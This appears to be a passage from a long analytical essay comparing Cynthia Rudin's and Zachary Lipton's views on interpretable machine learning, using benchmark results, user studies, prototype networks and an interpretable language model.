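In the 2025 essay, Rudin restricts the theory to noisy problems. She contrasts them with problems in which the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in this second group and says that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate both. She says such networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and that the theory explains why they can't.

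Rudin's earlier claims were broader. When she called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth in 2019, she made the case mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs, but added that some forms of interpretability did not reduce accuracy in computer vision either. By 2021, she and her colleagues had called the choice between the two "in general, a false dichotomy" and extended the claim to the hardest vision benchmarks.

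These statements don't contradict the essay, because the interpretable vision systems Rudin had in mind are also large neural networks. But the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect those systems to be as accurate as ordinary networks, so only tests can show whether they are.

Language also doesn't fit neatly into Rudin's division. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which the text so far seldom determines. This makes the problem very noisy, yet complex networks perform best on it. Evidently, even a noisy problem can require a complex model if no simple one can capture the pattern.

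Lipton wrote that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. He asked anyone who gives up predictive power for transparency to check that the reason is more than an institution's bias against new methods. He cited his work with colleagues on medical records over time, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with heavily processed inputs that were hard to interpret.

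Even a small gap in accuracy can matter a lot. If a black box is right about one more patient in every hundred than a simpler model, a health system with 100,000 patients would make 1,000 fewer correct predictions with the simpler model. Whether such a gap exists is an empirical question.

### What recent comparisons found

On tabular data, the usual black-box alternatives are boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used versions. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared LightGBM and XGBoost with interpretable models, including the EBM, by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of the EBM.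 On 16 artificial datasets, the EBM scored 0.9350, compared with about 0.930 for the boosted trees.

This supports Rudin, but the EBMs had an average of 2,278 components on the real datasets. The paper's own compact models, with roughly a hundred components, scored 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points below the leaders on average across all 40 datasets. Even these had far more components than the seven or so items Rudin says people can hold in mind.

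*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs did best overall. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, most of the other methods were hard to tell apart by performance, and GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the standard algorithm with only slightly lower accuracy. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, the methods differed clearly, and plain linear models came near the bottom. The choice of interpretable model therefore matters, as Rudin says. The study included no black boxes, so it can't measure any loss of accuracy from using interpretable models instead. But Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against a trade-off.

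In insurance, Laub and colleagues report that their interpretable network predicted better than both traditional and black-box methods in most of their comparisons. They were testing their own method, though, and Rudin has warned that machine-learning researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones.

The best evidence against Rudin comes from tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. These are large neural networks that learn from huge collections of artificial datasets. A user then supplies a table of past cases and some new ones, and the network predicts the new outcomes without the usual training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some recognisable structure inside TabPFN but says researchers still understand very little about how such models make predictions. These models are black boxes in Rudin's first sense because they are too complicated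 to follow.

TabArena, a public benchmark, tracks their rise. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its organisers chose 51 datasets from 1,053 to represent real-world tables. It rates methods by Elo, the system used in chess, in which a higher rating means winning more head-to-head comparisons. In one ranking from the original paper, *TabArena* (2025), a tuned LightGBM stood at 1,532 and the TabPFN of the time at 1,414. By October 2026, *Thinking in Depth* (2026) had TabPFN-3 at 1,729 and a tuned combination of CatBoost models at 1,468. A gap of that size means that TabPFN-3 should win about 82% of the time. *TabAbax* (2026), from November, lists 99 methods, with a model called Kumo-Tabular at 1,957 and TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859. (Ratings from different papers are not directly comparable, because each depends on which methods took part.)

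Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical accuracy gain of two to four percentage points over boosted trees. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best method on each TabArena dataset had, on average, 16.3% less error than a tuned CatBoost. If CatBoost were wrong 20% of the time, the best method would be wrong just under 17% of the time. The 16.3% figure overstates the gain a user could expect, because nobody knows in advance which method will be best. The gains also extend to fields where Rudin's advice matters most. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports results on a private collection of over 100 problems from healthcare, finance, insurance and other industries, where its model beat boosted trees that had been tuned for an hour.

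Those results mostly compare one black box with another. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) offers a more direct test, ranking methods on datasets with numerical outcomes. The EBM ranked above XGBoost but below TabPFN, which had an average rank of 1.63. The researchers used a foundation model to choose which inputs the EBM would combine. Rudin's advice allows this, since she objects to black boxes as the final model, not as tools for building it.

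These results support Rudin's older claim that a well-made interpretable model can match boosted trees on typical tabular data, provided that the model can be large. They count against her 2025 claim that complex networks don't help with noisy problems, since a collection of real-world tables surely contains many such problems. The gap is a few points on average, but it may not hold for a particular problem. For predicting re-arrest in Broward County, no method that Angelino and colleagues tried did better than a few rules.

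The accuracy gap may also narrow. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. A user can see how much each past case counted, although a complicated network still determines the weights. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing ones.

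Benchmarks with fixed datasets also miss a benefit Rudin considers important, which is that people can use an interpretable model to find and fix problems in the data. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Changing the algorithm affected performance by at most 1%. Because power engineers could understand the simpler models, they spotted errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm had. This is one project without a controlled comparison, but it shows how a model that is slightly less accurate on a fixed dataset could do better in practice.

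### Two proposals for the law

The benchmarks affect how Rudin's two policy proposals would work. The first would ban a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin suggests that selling the black box anyway might count as false advertising. To replace the income from secret formulas, she proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing the model to the public.

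A regulator would have to decide what "equally well" means. LightGBM's lead of 0.0014 AUC over the EBM is probably too small to matter, but a lead of three percentage points could exempt a foundation model from the ban. The regulator would also need to know whether anyone had searched properly for an alternative. A proof from CORELS could help, but it covers only one kind of model.

Rudin's second proposal, a duty to report how accurate interpretable methods are, avoids most of these difficulties. The developer would have to try such methods, and the buyer could decide whether any difference in accuracy justified choosing a black box. The rule would work whether or not interpretable models are less accurate, and it would produce the missing evidence on that question for individual applications.

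The main European laws in this debate require neither. Rudin reads the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, as requiring only an explanation of an automated decision, and she doubts that the explanation has to be accurate or faithful. Billa and colleagues say the GDPR and the EU's AI Act impose transparency requirements and a right to explanation for high-risk systems. A company could meet such duties without building an interpretable model for comparison. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Some national or industry-specific rule may go further.

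## Whether models called interpretable pass Lipton's tests

A law that favours interpretable models needs a way to tell which models qualify. Lipton's three forms of transparency can serve as tests, although a model may pass one and fail another.

### Simulatability: the whole model or one prediction

The three-rule list for re-arrest passes Lipton's simulatability test, because anyone can memorise it and apply it in seconds. A decision tree with a million end points fails, because nobody could read it all. Yet if the tree is evenly balanced, each prediction takes only about 20 yes-or-no questions. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He also concluded that no class of model is interpretable by nature, since a compact neural network can be more transparent than an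 unwieldy rule list.

Rudin relies on the second kind of simulatability in an appendix to her 2019 paper. She imagines a lender whose model refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Such a model could have hundreds of clauses, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies, because any one clause is enough for a refusal.

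Unlike a surrogate's explanation, this short reason is certain to be faithful, but it works only for refusals. To confirm an approval, someone has to check that no clause applies, and Rudin assumes the lender needn't justify approvals. The reason also doesn't tell applicants how to get the loan, since another clause may still apply after they fix the first problem. An auditor looking for discrimination would have to read the whole model. Rudin and colleagues later distinguished fully interpretable models from those whose predictions people can understand but whose workings they can't, and they generally prefer the first kind for tabular data.

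This shortcut doesn't work for generalized additive models. Each prediction is the sum of values from every curve, so in a model with hundreds of curves, even a prediction about one person is hard to simulate.

### Decomposability: what a weight means

Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can seem intuitive and still be fragile. His example is flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

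| Group | Vaccinated people | Flu among vaccinated | Unvaccinated people | Flu among unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Younger | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu in both age groups but more flu overall, because most of them are older and older people catch flu more often. A linear model that uses only vaccination gives it a weight of +7.2 percentage points. With age group added, the usual least-squares fit changes the weight to −6 points, halfway between the 10-point reduction among older people and the 2-point reduction among younger people.

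Both models are tiny and have inputs that everyone understands. The first is even correct as a prediction, because vaccinated people in this population are more likely overall to have flu than unvaccinated people. The mistake is to read the weight as the effect of the vaccine. Including age doesn't guarantee that the weight measures this effect, because people with weak immune systems may also be more likely to get vaccinated.

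A parameter can have an intuitive meaning that is wrong. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) wrote that whether a linear model is interpretable depends on what the word means. The model is interpretable if the word means simple, and with post-hoc methods it may be if the word means able to give verbal explanations. It "decidedly" is not if the word means explaining what the model depends on in the world. He wrote that the answers are nearly the opposite for human decision-makers.

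Lipton and Chai develop this view in the lecture slides that call "interpretable" a waste-basket category. They argue that interpreting a model requires a theory of what it represents, including which variables matter, how to measure them and how they relate. On this view, the table above has no interpretation until someone brings in outside knowledge about age and flu.

### Algorithmic transparency: many equally good models

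CORELS passes Lipton's third test unusually well, because it proves that no other rule list in its search has a better score. Deep networks fail it, since nobody can guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. But even when a model is proved to be the best, others may be almost as good. A slightly different dataset can produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same accuracy, and the same can happen to linear models with correlated inputs.

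Rudin considers this instability an advantage. She suspects it comes from a large Rashomon set, which would let experts add constraints or choose the model they find most interpretable without losing accuracy. Suppose one short list predicts re-arrest from age and another does equally well using employment. An expert who knows that the employment records are full of mistakes can choose the first.

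But someone who reads the lists as causal would see an apparent case for job training in the employment list and not in the age list. Because the lists are equally accurate, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either causal explanation, and both could be wrong. Rudin avoids this problem by treating such models as purely predictive. She writes that a variable's importance in them does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome.

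Even with her answer, equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, so the expert's choice of list may decide whether a particular young man with a job is released. Experts may also choose the list that fits what they already believe, which adds no evidence for the belief. Black boxes have the same problem, but it is harder to notice because training produces one of many good models and nobody sees the others.

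### A definition for each domain

Rudin defends her refusal to give one definition of interpretability by comparing it with accuracy. Nobody expects one accuracy score to suit both a search engine and a cancer test.

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Rudin whether "simpler" and "interpretable" should be separate ideas. He finds a political polling model that adjusts for education easier to explain than one that doesn't, even though the adjustment makes the model more complicated. Rudin agreed and said that her definition is "totally domain dependent" and that she also advocates interpretable neural networks for computer vision. The flu example supports Gelman's point, since the model with age has an extra input but is less likely to mislead.

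Rudin and colleagues also say that interpretable models let users decide whether to trust them but do not necessarily create trust. This position avoids Lipton's objection that a feeling of trust may serve no purpose, but it assumes that users can tell from the model when to distrust it.

A different definition for each domain can satisfy Lipton, because he asked for a specific definition, not a universal one. A claim such as "this list has three rules" is specific enough, and anyone can check it by counting. The word "interpretable" alone is too vague, because Rudin also applies it to lightly constrained models.

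Rudin and colleagues also expect the definition of "interpretable" to change during a project. They build many models, let experts choose among them, and use the experts' reasons to refine the definition for that problem. Lipton complained in his 2017 essay that machine-learning researchers invoke doctors' wishes but seldom ask doctors what they want, whereas Rudin and colleagues do consult the experts. But because the experts help shape the definition, their approval of the final model is weak evidence that it works. Testing whether the model helps new users do the job it is meant for would provide better evidence.

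### Experiments with transparent models

The largest early test had mixed results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people, most of them helped by a linear model, estimated apartment prices in New York. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether people could see its weights. For ordinary apartments, every version gave the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

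Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, so it passed a direct test of simulatability. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with its weights hidden, even though copying the model would have given them better estimates on average.

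The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the odd layout, so its price was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, produced the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the strange layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. The people who saw all eight weights had the most trouble guessing the model's predictions, although eight is barely above Rudin's limit of about seven.

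People could see the whole apartment model and still overlooked what it left out. This bears on Rudin's argument that judges could see what COMPAS leaves out if its formula were public. A judge who used one formula for years might do better than these participants, who were lay people spending a short time on an unfamiliar tool. The experiments also didn't test whether transparency helps people audit a model or contest its decisions. Still, publishing the COMPAS formula might help judges less than a sentence on each report saying that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

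### "This looks like that"

The image-recognition networks that Rudin recommends are called prototype networks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a group that included Rudin, built one called ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each containing a list of numbers.
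2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers from one patch of a training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the most similar cell.
4. It calculates a weighted sum of these scores for each species, and the species with the highest total is the prediction.

If d is the distance between two lists of numbers, their similarity score is log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant. The score is large when the lists nearly match and approaches zero as they move apart. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to that species' head scored 3.954, and the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

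People can inspect ProtoPNet's last two steps, but the first uses a deep network that nobody can work through by hand. The model therefore fails simulatability and is only partly decomposable. The weights in its final sum come from solving a convex problem, which algorithms can do reliably, but training the rest of the network has no such guarantee.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design ensures the first two, but the third depends on whether the parts that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person.

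*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that image patches ProtoPNet treats as similar may not look similar to people. After noise too faint for people to notice was added to an image, ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach. It still named the species correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the mismatch.

Unlike that test, a second one didn't require deliberate interference. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species into low-quality JPEG files. When they later showed the network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The network had learned to use traces of compression as a clue, while its explanations pointed to parts of birds.

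This could easily happen in medicine, where images come from different machines. Rudin cites a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment, and says that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. A prototype network might well expose reliance on a printed word, because the word sits in one place. But compression affects the whole image, so a highlighted patch can't show that it matters.

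Newer versions use vision transformers, networks in which every region of an image exchanges information with every other. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested whether the highlighted regions supply the evidence by making the networks process each region alone. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, depending on the method. Unfamiliar inputs could explain some of that drop, but retraining the networks under the same restriction recovered only part of it. In the examples shown in the paper, existing models still gave a part 75–95% of its original credit after the researchers painted over it with a plain colour.

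These explanations fail the standard that Rudin set for post-hoc methods. The similarity scores determine the prediction, but they depend partly on places the explanation doesn't show. Tomczyk and colleagues also offer a remedy that supports Rudin's wider programme. Their network processes parts separately and allows only labelled pairs to interact. Its average accuracy across 11 benchmarks was higher than that of the existing interpretable methods. The rank correlation between its scores and the effect of removing a part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. People can trust its explanation of where the evidence comes from, but a 40-layer network still determines what each part looks like.

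### Do the prototypes help people?

*HIVE* (2021) tested four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 people. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and a related prototype tree, were the kind Rudin recommends. Explanations made people trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and didn't help them distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Choosing an interpretable design therefore didn't prevent misplaced trust.

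Smaller studies suggest that presentation matters. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users named the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but they had only ten everyday classes to choose from. They judged only 27% of the prototypes completely useful. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) reports that users given ProtoPNet's explanations were right 51.5% of the time, which was not detectably better than guessing. Showing several image patches for each prototype raised this to 62.1%. One patch can leave people unsure whether the match concerns colour, shape or texture, and seeing several helps them narrow it down.

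Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, designed experiments for comparing prototype models through people's judgements. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapted their approach to heart recordings. Seven final-year medical students judged whether each prototype was a good example of a diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched a patient's recording. The results favoured ProtoSSL's prototypes. The paper warns that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have prototypes that people prefer, and says that human-judged similarity "must be measured per-model", which is close to what Lipton asked for. But the students saw only cases that the models had classified correctly, so the study can't show whether the prototypes would help a doctor catch a mistake.

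*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Two groups of 25 people studied a program that drove a simulated racing car in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Prototypes helped them anticipate its failures without raising their reported confidence in it, which is the result Rudin and colleagues hope for. However, this is one small study of a game, and the much larger *HIVE* experiments suggest the opposite for images.

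### Interpretable language models

Language is the hardest case for Rudin's approach, because the best models are enormous. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, presented Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "ranked-choice ballot counting", and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They then placed a layer of concepts just before the model's output, so that the score for any possible next token y is an exact sum:

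score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. For example, if the score for "goal" were 5, football might contribute 3, news reports 1 and the remainder 1. A user can also turn a concept up or down and see how the output changes.

Madsen and colleagues give a definition of the kind Lipton wanted. The variables in an explanation must be part of the model's real computation, and the explanation must predict what happens when someone changes them. Those changes must be of a kind that appeared in training. The concept labels must make sense to people, and the concepts must account for a stated share of the prediction. The condition about training addresses LIME's problem with artificial inputs. Steerling was trained on text with missing words, so removing a word to test its effect produces the kind of input it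 was trained on.

Steerling still fails Lipton's tests of simulatability, whether measured by model size or by the computation needed for a single prediction, and of algorithmic transparency. It passes decomposability only at the concept layer, and even there Madsen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender. They write that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

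The accuracy results are encouraging for Rudin. The concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same across a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison didn't include the leading language models, so nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for them.

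Madsen and colleagues also found that interpretability improved with scale on four measures. Larger models identified concepts more accurately, separated known concepts from unknown ones more cleanly, relied less on the unexplained remainder, and had internal representations that better matched the concept labels. These measures describe the model, not its users. The apartment experiments are a reason for caution, because people who could see every weight of a far simpler model still missed its largest mistake.
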